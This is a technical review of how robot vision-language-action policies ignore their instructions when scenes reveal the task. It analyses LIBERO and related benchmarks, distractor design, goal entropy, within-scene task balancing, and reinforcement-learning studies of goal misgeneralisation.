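Some of these averages depend heavily on a few tasks. Nine of the 11 successes with identical bowls came from a single task. In the Spatial layouts, the robot succeeded in only three of 160 episodes (1.9%) when the object changed from a bowl to a ramekin or a box of cookies, compared with 37.7% on the new Object tasks.

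The most striking result is π0.5's zero on the 13 tasks with new destinations. Twelve of them use Spatial layouts, where every original demonstration ends with a bowl on the plate. The words "on the plate" therefore add no information in those scenes, and a policy can fit the data without attending to them. LIBERO-Goal does contain demonstrations of putting a bowl on the stove, but they did not help π0.5 with a similar request in a Spatial layout.

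Hou and Zhao conclude that the model almost completely ignores the destination. This is plausible, but they report success only on the new task. Without a separate score for the original task, like the one in LIBERO-CF, it is hard to know whether the robot failed because it put the bowl on the plate as usual or because it headed for the stove and dropped the bowl.

Their comparison with other models is less informative. π0 succeeded on only 8.6% of the new tasks, but it also succeeded on only 48.3% of the original ones, about half of what Fang and colleagues measured with the official LIBERO version. A policy that fails half of its familiar tasks will fail many new ones even if it understands the instructions.

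### Training on the new tasks

Hou and Zhao then added some of the new tasks to the training data. They fine-tuned π0.5 in five configurations and tested each one on the new tasks it had trained on.

| Training tasks | Demonstrations | Test episodes | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | 56 | 10 | 3.75% | 90.0% |
| 5 new and 1 original | 300 | 50 | 0% | 28.0% |
| 5 new and all 40 original | about 2,000 | 50 | 0% | 4.0% |
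| 16 new | about 2,400 | 80 | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 new and all 40 original | 4,093 | 80 | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The 90% for a single task shows that the robot can learn the movement. It doesn't show that the robot uses language, because with only one task, a policy that ignores its goal could score 100%. Hou and Zhao attribute the result to memorisation.

The rise from 0% to 28% is the paper's main evidence that several tasks per scene can help. But a policy that ignored its goal could also have scored fairly well on this test. If the five new tasks share one layout, as the description of "same-scene" training suggests, a policy that always did one of them would score 20%. The 28% is 14 successes in 50 episodes, and as worked out above, such a policy would do at least that well by luck about one time in nine. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the policy learned to choose between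 tasks.

#### The dilution result

When Hou and Zhao added all 40 original tasks to the five new ones, success on the new tasks fell from 28% (14 successes) to 4% (two successes). This drop, which they call a dilution effect, is too large to put down to chance.

One possible cause is that the larger run included less training on the new tasks. Both runs lasted 200,000 steps with eight examples per step, but the new tasks made up five of six tasks in the smaller run and five of 45 in the larger one. If each run sampled its tasks about equally, the larger run had 7.5 times fewer examples of the new tasks.

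The other possible cause is that the model could still fit about half of its data from the scene alone, without reading the instruction. Five new tasks can add a second goal to at most five of the ten Spatial layouts. That leaves at least five tasks in Spatial, ten in Object and eight in Long that don't share a scene with another task, or at least 23 of the 45 training tasks. Hou and Zhao's experiment can't separate the two explanations. Training the larger mixture for 7.5 times as many steps would have helped, since the model would then have practiced the new tasks equally in both runs.

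The runs with 16 new tasks are no more encouraging. Training on these tasks alone reduced success on them from 26.2% to 6.2%. Hou and Zhao suggest that the original model passed some of them because they resembled the original tasks, and that it lost this ability when trained without the original data. Adding that data back brought success to 27.5%, or 22 successes in 80 episodes, where the starting rate would have given 21.

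Hou and Zhao also ran the two models trained on mixtures through the whole benchmark, with 20 episodes per task. On the 59 new tasks, the model trained with five of them scored 22.8% and the model trained with 16 scored 20.4%, compared with 21.4% for the original π0.5. Success with new destinations rose from zero to 6.2% and 5.0%, respectively, but success on the 40 original tasks fell from 93.8% to 89.5% and 85.5%.

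#### Does sharing a scene eliminate visual shortcuts?

Hou and Zhao write that giving several tasks the same starting scene works by "completely eliminating visual shortcuts". This is nearly right for a test, because if the k tasks are mutually exclusive and equally common, a policy that ignores its goal can't score above 1/k.

The claim is too strong for training. A dataset can include shared scenes and still contain many layouts with only one task, as the larger mixtures did. Even in a shared scene, the goal is uncertain only at the start, because the arm's position reveals it after the first moves. When every demonstration starts from the same layout, the policy can still use the instruction shortcut, learning one fixed movement per sentence.

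The experiments are too small to support the paper's further conclusion that the results reveal "a fundamental limitation of current VLA models". They used a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. They compared the five training runs on only five or ten test episodes per task. In the paper's own measurements, π0.5 succeeded in 97.0% of episodes on the ten original LIBERO-Goal tasks, which all share one scene. The model can evidently learn ten goals in one layout, so something about this particular training setup probably held it back.

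### Whether goal use carries over to other scenes

Xie and Alanwar's results suggest that a policy that learns to follow instructions in one scene with many goals doesn't automatically follow them in other scenes, so adding a few such scenes may not fix a whole dataset. They replaced the instruction in LIBERO scenes with that of another task feasible in the same scene, then checked every task's success conditions to see which task the robot completed.

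Separate OpenVLA-OFT models, each trained on one suite, completed the newly requested task in 97% of episodes on Goal and at most 1% on Object. Xie and Alanwar also tested a single model trained on all four suites, which scored 98% on Goal and 0% on Object. It followed its instructions on Goal, where the training data had made them necessary, but ignored them on Object, where the layout had been enough to identify the task.

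π0.5 was less extreme. On Goal it also completed the requested task in 97% of episodes. On Object it completed the requested task in 28% and the scene's usual task in 30%, and did neither in the remaining 42%. The instruction affected its behavior there, but often only enough to disrupt the old task. Since both models had trained on LIBERO, the data alone do not determine how far a policy ignores redundant instructions.

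A network can fail on LIBERO-Object while still retaining the instruction. Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of policies and could accurately read off which object the instruction had named. Yet on LIBERO-Object, 86.5% to 98.3% of the robots' attempts, depending on the model, were still at the original target.

### Training with several candidates in every scene

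InstructMove goes further by putting competing candidates in every scene and varying the objects and layouts. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 100 demonstrations per task and tested them in new layouts. They measured how often the gripper came close to the requested object, which separates choosing the object from lifting it. The models included GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, and Motus, which builds on a video-generation model.

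The number of candidates gives a different ceiling for each kind of instruction.

| What identifies the target | Candidates | Ceiling for one approach per episode | π0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | Motus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of object | 6 | 17% | 34% | 82% | 76% | 41% |
| Attribute, such as colour or size | 3 | 33% | 44% | 81% | 76% | 69% |
| Position relative to another object | 2 | 50% | 36% | 46% | 50% | 51% |

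All four models beat the ceiling when the instruction named a kind of object or an attribute, and π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 beat it by a wide margin. None clearly beat it when the instruction identified the object by its position. A policy that understood "cup" but not "left of the bowl" would approach one of the two cups and be right half the time, so the raw scores of about 50% are no evidence that the models used the spatial relation.

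The ceilings in the table are approximate. A gripper can come close to several objects in one episode, so a goal-blind policy could exceed them. This makes the spatial results even less impressive, and small margins such as π0's 44% against 33% deserve some caution.

Zhao and colleagues also tested π0.5 by changing the instruction in 100 fixed scenes with objects absent from training. The model approached the original target in 74% of episodes and a newly named one in 72%. This is very different from its behavior in the single-task layouts of LIBERO-Object, and suggests that goal use can extend to new objects when the whole training set requires it. But InstructMove also differs from LIBERO in its objects, robots and scoring. Nobody has yet trained the same model on matched sets of these scenes, one with several demonstrated goals per layout and one with a single goal.

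The simulated data also helped on a real two-armed robot, in trials with at least five similar-looking objects beside the target. After training on 200 real demonstrations, π0.5 approached the right object in 19 of 50 trials and lifted it in 11. Adding 2,000 simulated demonstrations raised these counts to 34 and 18. The simulated set was ten times larger than the real one and contained more varied objects, so the gain cannot be attributed to competing candidates alone.

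Even in these scenes, π0.5 still reached for objects when its instruction gave it no valid target. When Zhao and colleagues left the instruction empty, it approached an object in all 100 episodes and lifted one in 64. When they named an object that wasn't there, it approached something in 99 and lifted something in 66. Every training task in these scenes involved picking something up, so the goal determined which object to grasp but not whether to grasp at all. Teaching a robot to hold still would require demonstrations in which that is the right response.

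## Distractor objects

Extra objects in a scene can improve a policy in two ways. Training in clutter may make a robot more robust by improving its ability to find and grasp its target. Extra objects can also make the robot need its goal input, because it can no longer tell from the scene alone which object to fetch. Researchers often call every non-target object a distractor, but only some distractors make the goal necessary.

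A candidate object is the target in some training episodes with a given layout, while a mere distractor is present in that layout but is never the target. For example, if a robot has to put one item from a table into a basket, and the items always start in the same places, any item that is never the target is a mere distractor.

| Objects on the table | Target in the demonstrations | Goal entropy at the start | Best goal-blind success |
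|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | Always the soup | 0 bits | 100% |
| Soup, milk, ketchup | Always the soup | 0 bits | 100% |
| Soup, milk, ketchup | Soup or milk, equally often | 1 bit | 50% |
| Soup, milk, ketchup | Each of the three, equally often | 1.58 bits | 33% |

Adding milk and ketchup only as distractors may make the soup harder to find, but a policy that always fetches the soup is still always right. The last three rows have identical starting images and differ only in which objects the demonstrators fetched.

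### Clutter that leaves the task obvious

LIBERO-Object is a natural test of whether distractors alone make a policy use its goal input. Its ten scenes, whose contents Jiang and colleagues list, each have a target and five other objects, all from the same pool of ten groceries. Every grocery appears in six scenes but is the target in only one, which is why goal-blind policies succeed there almost every time.

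The distractors even help reveal the target. Salad dressing is on the table in six scenes, and five of those also contain ketchup. In the one without ketchup, the target is always the alphabet soup. A policy could therefore identify that task from the salad dressing and the missing ketchup, without recognising the soup. The objects in each of the other nine scenes reveal the target in a similar way.

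Agents can still ignore their goal input when every scene contains the same objects, if each arrangement has its own target. Jiang and colleagues also tested six real scenes that contained the same six objects in different layouts. When they asked for an object other than the layout's original target, π0.5 went for the original target in 80.8% of trials and the requested object in 10.8%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94.2% and 4.2%.

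Adding random clutter to a scene can leave the task just as easy to identify without the goal input. The randomised version of RoboTwin 2.0 varies clutter, textures, lighting, table height and camera position. The goal-blind policy that Chen and colleagues trained mostly on these randomised scenes still identified the task from the first frame in 99.92% of 5,000 randomised test episodes, compared with 99.96% of 5,000 clean ones.

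A cue that identifies the task doesn't always become a shortcut, though. Xie and Alanwar fine-tuned OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal twice, once with a square in the corner of every training image, coloured according to the task, and once without squares. They then gave the first model instructions that conflicted with the square. It completed the requested task in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for the model trained without squares. They attribute this to the model's pretrained language pathway, which already fitted the data, so training put little pressure on the model to use the square. Likewise, a model trained on scenes whose distractors identify the task could learn to ignore the instruction, but won't necessarily do so.

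### What training in clutter has achieved

The clearest evidence about robustness comes from a policy with no goal input. In *Reconciling Reality through Simulation*, Li, Torne and colleagues (2024) scanned real scenes into a simulator, trained policies there with reinforcement learning, and transferred them to a real arm. When the task was to put a mug on a shelf, adding random distractors during training raised success from 30% to 70% in clutter and from 60% to 100% without clutter. The researchers take the second gain as a sign that distractors help a policy transfer from simulation to reality. The samples are small, with at least ten trials per figure. Since this policy had only one task, the gains can't have come from better use of a goal.

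VLAs also struggle in clutter. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 scenes in SimplerEnv by adding 1 to 12 household objects at random. Success fell from 71.1% to 47.0% for π0, from 74.3% to 48.0% for CogACT and from 58.7% to 24.0% for SpatialVLA. The test measures robustness, because the researchers left out any distractor that would make the instruction ambiguous and never asked for a distractor instead of the usual target.

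Many of the problems were physical. For example, π0's arm hit a distractor in 84.0% of episodes. The robots also reached for the wrong objects, such as a screwdriver instead of a spoon. They may have failed to recognise the spoon, so this error doesn't show that a policy ignored the word "spoon".

#### Editing distractors into old recordings

Recording demonstrations in many cluttered scenes takes time. Pakdamansavoji, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Robotic Manipulation Robustness via NICE Scene Surgery*, edit existing recordings instead. Their method, NICE, finds the objects in an image and makes copies in which it removes some non-target objects and fills in the background, gives them new textures, or replaces one with a generated object of similar size. The target, the instruction and the recorded actions stay the same.

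The researchers fine-tuned four versions of π0 to perform four skills with a real robot arm: picking, moving, putting and stacking. All four versions trained on the same 42 distractor-free demonstrations per skill, and three also trained on additional data. The researchers tested each version in 216 scenarios with 0 to 16 distractors.

| Additional training data per skill | Success | Collisions | Reached for a non-target |
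|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 38% | 34% |
| 9 demonstrations with eight distractors | 53% | 22% | 16% |
| 45 demonstrations with varied clutter | 65% | 27% | 14% |
| 54 edited copies of the 9 demonstrations | 64% | 15% | 10% |

Rasouli and colleagues report the same success and collision rates for policies trained with no distractors and with 45 cluttered demonstrations. The two papers share authors and probably describe the same runs, so they shouldn't count as independent results.

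The 45 demonstrations more than double the training data, so some of their benefit may come from extra practice at grasping. The edited copies contain no new movements, so their advantage over the nine originals probably comes from the more varied images, although the copies also give those nine demonstrations more weight in training.

The drop in reaching for non-targets, from 34% to 10%, could come from the policy learning what the usual targets look like rather than from better instruction following. Pakdamansavoji and colleagues never change which object is the target in a recording, so their edits don't add a second goal to any scene. To measure goal use, they would have had to ask the policy for one of the distractors.

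#### Extra objects at test time only

In *Sight*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) added two non-target bottles, but no new training demonstrations, to a simulated task in which a two-armed robot holds two targets. π0.5's success rate fell from 42% to 8%. When the instructions were rewritten to say which arm should handle which object, it still fell from 43% to 7%. Their full method, which also trains the policy's visual attention on the target and the active gripper, succeeded 56% of the time without the extra bottles and 16% with them.

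This is again a test of robustness. Wang and colleagues counted completed tasks, so the results don't show whether the arms reached for the wrong bottles or the bottles got in the way. They also asked a real robot for one of several candidate objects, and their method raised success from 47% to 76%. That test is closer to measuring goal use, but the gain came from a different training method, not from adding distractors.

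### Scenes in which other objects could be the target

*ROBOGROUND* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) went further towards making the goal necessary. Its 24,000 demonstrations, generated in RoboCasa, have up to ten distractors per scene. Targets and distractors come from the same collection of 3,526 objects, so a distractor in one scene can be the target in another.

In a smaller experiment, they trained one policy on 3,000 original RoboCasa demonstrations and another on 3,000 generated ones. They measured how often each policy's gripper touched the right object in cluttered scenes, with 50 test episodes for each kind of instruction.

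| What identifies the target | Contact after original data | Contact after generated data |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 26% | 42% |
| Position | 20% | 52% |
| Common sense, from an everyday situation | 26% | 40% |

The two policies did about equally well in the original, simpler scenes (80% and 78%), so the generated data helped specifically with the harder tests. But those data also contained the kinds of instruction used in the tests, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement came from robustness to clutter, better language understanding, or greater use of the goal.

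In a larger comparison, Huang and colleagues tested policies with and without language input. ACT, which has none, touched the right object in 47.3% of episodes in the simple scenes and 15.3% to 18.5% in the cluttered ones. GR-1, which receives the instruction, did so in 85.3% of episodes in the simple scenes and 43.0% to 54.5% in the cluttered ones. GR-1's rate was less than twice ACT's in the simple scenes but about three times as high in the cluttered ones, as one would expect if the cluttered scenes contain fewer clues about the target. However, the two policies also have different designs, so language may not explain the whole difference.

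*MESA* (2026), a benchmark that varies both the set of objects and their positions between episodes, tests this more directly by giving π0.5 random instructions from the benchmark. The policy's success rate fell substantially, and it succeeded only when it happened to attempt the right task. Some of the drop may have come from instructions that made no sense in the scene. Even so, the result is very different from that on LIBERO-Object, where some policies barely need the right instruction.

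Such variety may also make learning harder. A smaller policy that reached 90.7% on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 LIBERO tasks, did poorly on the tasks in *MESA*. The researchers suspect that because the objects and positions change, the policy must be better at connecting words to camera images.

### How to choose the objects

Distractors that resemble the target provide harder practice. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) argues that VLAs may cope with arbitrary clutter but still grasp the wrong object when it looks like the target, such as a fork near a spoon. Similarity also affects how much of the instruction a robot needs. If there is only one cup, the robot can follow "pick up the blue cup" without using the word "blue". Adding a cup in another colour makes the word matter, but only if other episodes ask for that cup. Otherwise,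 a policy can learn to tell the cups apart and always take the blue one without using the instruction.

Distractors should also come from the same pool as the targets. Otherwise, a policy can learn which objects are ever targets and ignore the rest. LIBERO-Object shows that a shared pool isn't enough. Each scene contains six of its ten groceries, but each target always appears with the same five distractors, so the goal entropy is zero. Suppose a designer instead picked one of the ten groceries at random as the target for each episode, added five of the other nine at random, and scattered all six. Each grocery on the table would then be equally likely to be the target, so the goal entropy would be log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

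The rules for choosing and placing distractors can also reveal the target. Rasouli and colleagues kept a gap around the target so that the gripper could reach it. In a training set, a policy could learn to pick the object with the most space around it, unless every object had the same gap. Huang and colleagues excluded distractors that shared the target's distinguishing attribute. If the target is the only red object and several others are green, it may stand out without any instruction. NICE never edits the target, so any visible traces of editing would mark an object as a distractor. None of the three papers tested whether policies learn these possible shortcuts.

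It is safer to build the whole scene first and then pick the target at random from the objects that an instruction can clearly identify. The designer can check for leaks by training a classifier to predict the target from the first image alone. With six equally likely targets, the classifier should be right about one time in six on new scenes.

### Making every object a target

In each layout, every object that the robot can handle should be the target in some episodes. If no layout repeats exactly, it is enough that the layout doesn't predict the target. Objects that are never targets can still make a policy more robust, but they don't make the goal necessary.

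LIBERO-Object could follow this rule without a larger dataset. It has 500 demonstrations, 50 for each of its ten scenes. If demonstrators fetched all six groceries in every scene equally often, there would be about eight demonstrations for each combination of scene and target. Each grocery would still be the target in about 50 demonstrations, because it appears in six scenes. But the best possible score for a goal-blind policy would fall from 100% to about 17%.

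## Balancing tasks within scenes

Giving every task the same number of demonstrations does not ensure that a policy uses its instructions. LIBERO provides 50 demonstrations per task, yet some policies barely need their instructions on LIBERO-Object. If a dataset matches ten tasks one to one with ten scenes, the tasks are perfectly balanced, but a policy can still identify each task from the scene alone.

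The goal entropy has two parts:

H(G|O) = H(G) − I(G;O)

H(G) is the uncertainty about the goal before observing the scene, and I(G;O) is how much of that uncertainty the observation removes. H(G) is highest when every task has the same number of demonstrations, and for ten tasks this maximum is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The observation then removes all 3.3 bits in the one-to-one dataset, but almost none at the start of an episode in LIBERO-Goal, where the ten tasks share a scene.

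LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Object have the same number of tasks and demonstrations, so they are equally balanced overall. Yet Xie and Alanwar's OpenVLA-OFT models followed changed instructions on Goal and almost never did on Object. The suites contain different tasks, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but overall balance clearly wasn't enough to make the policy follow changed instructions on Object, and tasks have to be balanced within each scene.

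### The cost of an uneven split

Recording two goals in a scene helps less if one of them is rare. When a scene has two goals and the common one makes up a share p of its demonstrations, the goal entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Split between two goals | Goal entropy | Score for always doing the common task, at the same split |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 bit | 50% |
| 80/20 | 0.72 bits | 80% |
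| 90/10 | 0.47 bits | 90% |
| 95/5 | 0.29 bits | 95% |
| 99/1 | 0.08 bits | 99% |

Suppose the two goals in a scene need different first moves, and 95% of the demonstrations are for one goal. The best policy that ignores the goal gives the common move a probability of 0.95. Its loss is 0.07 bits on each common demonstration and 4.3 bits on each rare one, which averages to 0.29 bits. Using the goal would therefore reduce the average loss by only 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit if the split were 50/50.

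Opposite skews can also cancel out in the overall count. If 95% of the demonstrations in one kitchen are of opening the drawer and 95% in another are of moving the cup, the dataset as a whole is split 50/50, but the goal entropy within each kitchen is still only 0.29 bits. Merging datasets from different laboratories can create the same problem on a larger scale.

In Fang and colleagues' real-robot scenes, 20 demonstrations of the usual task and one of each of two other tasks give a goal entropy of 0.53 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for an even three-way split. Adding a second demonstration of each rarer task raises the entropy to 0.82 bits. It also doubled the number of demonstrations π0.5 had of the movements in those tasks, so its better results on them can't be attributed to balance alone.

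### A sampling procedure

A designer can correct some of the skew without recording anything new, by changing how often training uses each demonstration:

1. Group the demonstrations by scene, and list the goals that have at least one demonstration in each.
2. Draw a scene.
3. Draw one of that scene's goals, giving each the same probability.
4. Draw a demonstration of that goal in that scene, and then a moment from it.

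If a scene's k recorded goals are drawn equally often and the starting states match across goals, the goal entropy at the start of an episode is log₂ k bits. The average over the dataset depends on how often each scene is drawn. Suppose 90 scenes have one goal each and ten scenes have four. Drawing all scenes equally often gives an average of 0.2 bits. Drawing half of the examples from the ten scenes with four goals raises it to 1 bit but gives the agent less practice in the other 90. Single-goal scenes may have lowered the average in this way in LangGap, where adding the 40 original tasks reduced success on the new ones.

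Sampling frames from the demonstrations can bring back some of the skew. Suppose one goal's demonstrations last 200 frames and another's last 400, and the goal is ambiguous only in the first ten frames. If the sampler draws both goals equally often and then picks a frame uniformly from a demonstration, opening frames make up 5% of the short task's samples and 2.5% of the long task's. The short task then supplies twice as many of the frames where the policy needs its goal input. Sampling the opening frames separately, in equal numbers for each goal, avoids this. Balancing the goals doesn't help on later frames, because they already reveal the task.

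#### What reweighting cannot do

Reweighting can't add a combination of scene and goal that nobody recorded. If every demonstration in a scene shows the drawer opening, every sample from that scene will have that goal, whatever the weights.

When a scene lacks examples of some goals, longer recordings can sometimes supply them. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) describes a real-robot dataset in which an arm presses four coloured buttons in a set order, or puts three vegetable-shaped puzzle pieces into their slots. The researchers cut these recordings into single-stage clips, each with its own instruction, so that one table provides examples of several goals. The ten collections contain 1,227 demonstrations, about 13 hours in total, and use different orders. The order needs to vary because if green always followed red, an arm resting near the red button would reveal that the next goal was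 green. The puzzle also reveals something about the next goal, since a piece already in its slot can't be the target.

Reweighting also repeats rare demonstrations. In a scene with 20 demonstrations of one task and one of each of two others, sampling the goals equally uses each rare demonstration 20 times as often as each common one. The effective sample size is a standard measure of the resulting loss of information. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared sampling probabilities, and it estimates how many equally weighted demonstrations would provide about as much statistical information.

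| How training samples the 22 demonstrations | Share of the usual task | Goal entropy | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every demonstration equally often | 91% | 0.53 bits | 22 |
| Goals in proportion to the square root of their counts | 69% | 1.20 bits | 14 |
| Every goal equally often | 33% | 1.58 bits | 4.4 |

The square-root rule is a compromise that recovers much of the entropy and keeps more of the variety. When a single recording is repeated heavily, a large network can also learn to recognise it by its lighting and small errors in object placement. The network can then fit the rare demonstration without using the instruction, so the calculated 1.58 bits overstate how much it depends on the goal. A few more real demonstrations of the rare task, from varied starting positions, help more than many repeats of one.

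### Evidence from robots

No published experiment appears to vary only the balance within scenes for a goal-conditioned policy. A simple version could record two tasks in two scenes and train a separate policy on each of several splits, from 50/50 in both scenes to 100/0 in one and 0/100 in the other. Every split would have 100 demonstrations per scene and 100 per task, so only the balance within scenes would change. Testing each policy on all four combinations of scene and task would show how skewed the data within a scene can be before the policy stops following the goal.

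The closest evidence from robots comes from *CUPID* (2025), which presents a method for finding the demonstrations that help or harm a policy. The method runs the trained policy and estimates how much each demonstration contributed to its successes and failures. In one test, a robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf, either horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book was stacked on top. The two movements were equally common in the training data, but each appeared more often with one background colour.

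The researchers tested the policy against a white background, which had mostly appeared with the horizontal pull in the demonstrations. The policy succeeded in 44% of 25 trials. It often pulled horizontally when a book was stacked on top, which made the stacked book fall. After the method removed demonstrations it identified as harmful, mostly horizontal pulls against white, a retrained policy succeeded in 84%. Balancing the dataset overall had failed in the way the entropy calculation predicts, and rebalancing within a background largely fixed the problem.

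Another test suggests that a modest skew in the training data can make a policy default to one behavior. The robot could move a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle by sliding it or by picking it up first, and the training data contained two sliding demonstrations for every pick-up demonstration. The policy always slid the bin. When the researchers secretly changed the bin's weight distribution, which made sliding unreliable, the policy failed every time.

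Neither policy received a goal. The stacked book was visible in the image, and in the bin task nothing told the robot which method to use. The results therefore show how imitation policies respond to skewed data, but not whether an instruction would have overridden the skew.

### How many disambiguating episodes are needed?

Perfect balance may be unnecessary. If the shortcut fails in even a few episodes, an agent might learn to stop relying on it. Reinforcement-learning researchers have tested this in video games and mazes by varying how often, or how far, the reward moves from its usual place.

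The evidence is indirect because these agents had no separate goal input. Each had a single fixed goal, such as reaching a coin that was visible in its observations. The coin's position is similar to an instruction, and its usual place corresponds to the scene shortcut.

#### Moving the coin more often

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

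They then placed the coin at a random position in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels, or about 2,000, greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in a larger share reduced the failure further.

An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so the raw rate of coin collection is misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured this in *CoinRun* on 50,000 levels with random coin positions. A standard agent, trained only with the coin at the end, collected it in 59.13% of levels, while a crude program that moved and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50%. Langosco and colleagues allowed for such accidents by counting how often an agent would have hit an invisible coin. Even their agents trained without any random coin placement missed the coin slightly less often than this baseline predicted.

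#### Moving the coin further

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, varied the distance instead. They placed the coin at random within a stretch at the right-hand end of each level and made the stretch longer from one experiment to the next. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in the level. The results are averages over ten training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes.

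Most of these training levels had the coin at least a little short of the end, so the shortcut was often wrong, though never by much. The result therefore doesn't show that a few unusual episodes are enough. A small range was less effective in another game, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the upper right corner of a maze. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

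#### Different thresholds in different tasks

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested much smaller shares of "distinguishing" levels, down to one in 100,000. A level is distinguishing if an agent earns less reward there by pursuing the wrong goal. In one maze game, a mouse has to reach cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish. In a third game, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and an agent trained where keys are scarce may learn to hoard them.

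With random sampling of levels, the agents needed about 10% distinguishing levels in the corner and key games, but only about 1% in the dish game. At a 1% share, the corner agent still went to the corner after training on roughly 15,000 mazes with the cheese out of its usual place (calculated from the training settings), so the absolute number of examples doesn't explain the difference from CoinRun.

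A simple bound shows why training can fail when only a small share of levels are distinguishing. If the return on every level lies between 0 and 1 and a share α of the levels are distinguishing, a policy that always pursues the wrong goal can lose at most α in average return. If training stops within ε of the best possible return, and α is no larger than ε, it can end with such a policy. Like the bound on training loss, this shows only that the failure is possible.

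How noticeable the shortcut is also matters. In the dish game, the input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. Encoding the dish only once made ordinary training fairly robust, even with few distinguishing levels. Longer training helped a little. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, the dish agent gradually stopped making the mistake after 200 million steps, but at lower shares even 1.5 billion steps weren't enough to match the best methods. So there is no reason to adopt 2% or 10% as a rule for robot instructions.

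### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main proposal is to find the rare distinguishing levels and train on them more often. They do this with regret, which for a policy π on a level θ is

regret(π, θ) = (best possible expected return on θ) − (expected return of π on θ).

An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, and high regret when the cheese is somewhere else it could have reached. A program that searches for levels with high regret will therefore find distinguishing levels without anyone labelling them.

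The simpler of two methods trains the agent on levels from a store of 4,096. It draws new levels from the ordinary training distribution, estimates the agent's regret on each and stores those with the highest regret. The other method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored levels, for example by moving a wall, so one rare level can lead to many similar ones. As the agent learns to go to the cheese, its regret on these levels falls and other levels replace them.

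In the corner game, all the regret-based versions worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, while random sampling failed at that share. ACCEL worked in all three games at every share above zero when it had the exact best return for each level.

Selecting levels by low score rather than high regret can favor impossible levels. An agent scores zero in a maze where walls block the cheese, but its regret is also zero because no agent could do better. When the researchers selected for low scores, about 80% of the stored corner mazes were impossible in most runs, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

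Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose worst-case regret is smallest. The researchers prove that a policy within ε of this optimum has an expected return within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. The guarantee assumes a perfect search for high-regret levels, and the practical methods fell short of it in several ways:

- **Very rare levels.** The simpler method can't store a level that it has never drawn. ACCEL had the same problem when its edits left the cheese in the corner. When the edits could move the cheese, it succeeded even if the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels.
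- **Wrong estimates of regret.** The best possible return is usually unknown, so the practical version uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved on that level. In the key game, agents seldom did well by chance on levels with few chests, so this estimate was too low. ACCEL then did worse than random sampling.
- **Blind spots.** Some agents reached the cheese in most parts of a maze but still missed it in a few positions.

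For a robot that follows instructions, this would mean choosing pairs of scenes and goals by regret. The designer would need a simulator that can set up any feasible pair and score the result correctly. With a fixed set of demonstrations, a program could give more weight to pairs on which the policy does badly, but it could not try pairs that nobody recorded.

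## Changing the goal partway through an episode

When several tasks start from the same scene, a policy needs its goal input only until their demonstrations diverge. Once the arm is moving towards a drawer, for example, the task can be inferred from its position, and I(A;G|O) falls towards zero. A policy trained on such data can follow its first instruction correctly and ignore a new one a second later. For the goal to matter throughout an episode, the training data must also include demonstrations in which the robot switches to a new goal partway through.

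### One episode, step by step

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, traced this leak in two LIBERO-Spatial tasks that start from the same layout. One of two identical bowls is on a stove and the other is on a cabinet, and the instruction says which one to put on a plate. (This shared layout lowers the goal-blind ceiling on Spatial from 100% to about 90%.)

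The researchers sent π0.5 towards one bowl, then changed the instruction to name the other, running 40 episodes for each switching time. Using episodes without a switch, they also trained a simple classifier to identify the task from the policy's image features, computed with an empty instruction. They then measured how far the policy's planned movement shifts towards the other bowl when the instruction names it. A response of 1 is the full shift needed, and 0 is no shift.

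| Control step | Classifier accuracy without the instruction | Response to the other instruction | Switches followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Chance (50%) | 0.93 | 40 of 40 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.42 | 18 of 40 |
| 20 | Above 93% | 0.01 | 0 of 40 |
| 30 | Above 93% | 0.13 | 0 of 40 |
| 60 | Above 93% | 0.45 | 0 of 40 |

At step 0 the two goals are equally likely, so the goal entropy is 1 bit. By step 10 the classifier was always right, and the entropy was close to zero. With π0's features the classifier was right 96% of the time, which leaves at most 0.24 bits. The gripper typically closes on a bowl between steps 37 and 51, so π0.5 stopped following new instructions well before it touched anything. In a separate test where the instruction switched between steps 12 and 42, π0.5 put the bowl from the original instruction on the plate in 71.9% of episodes and completed neither task in 26.9%.

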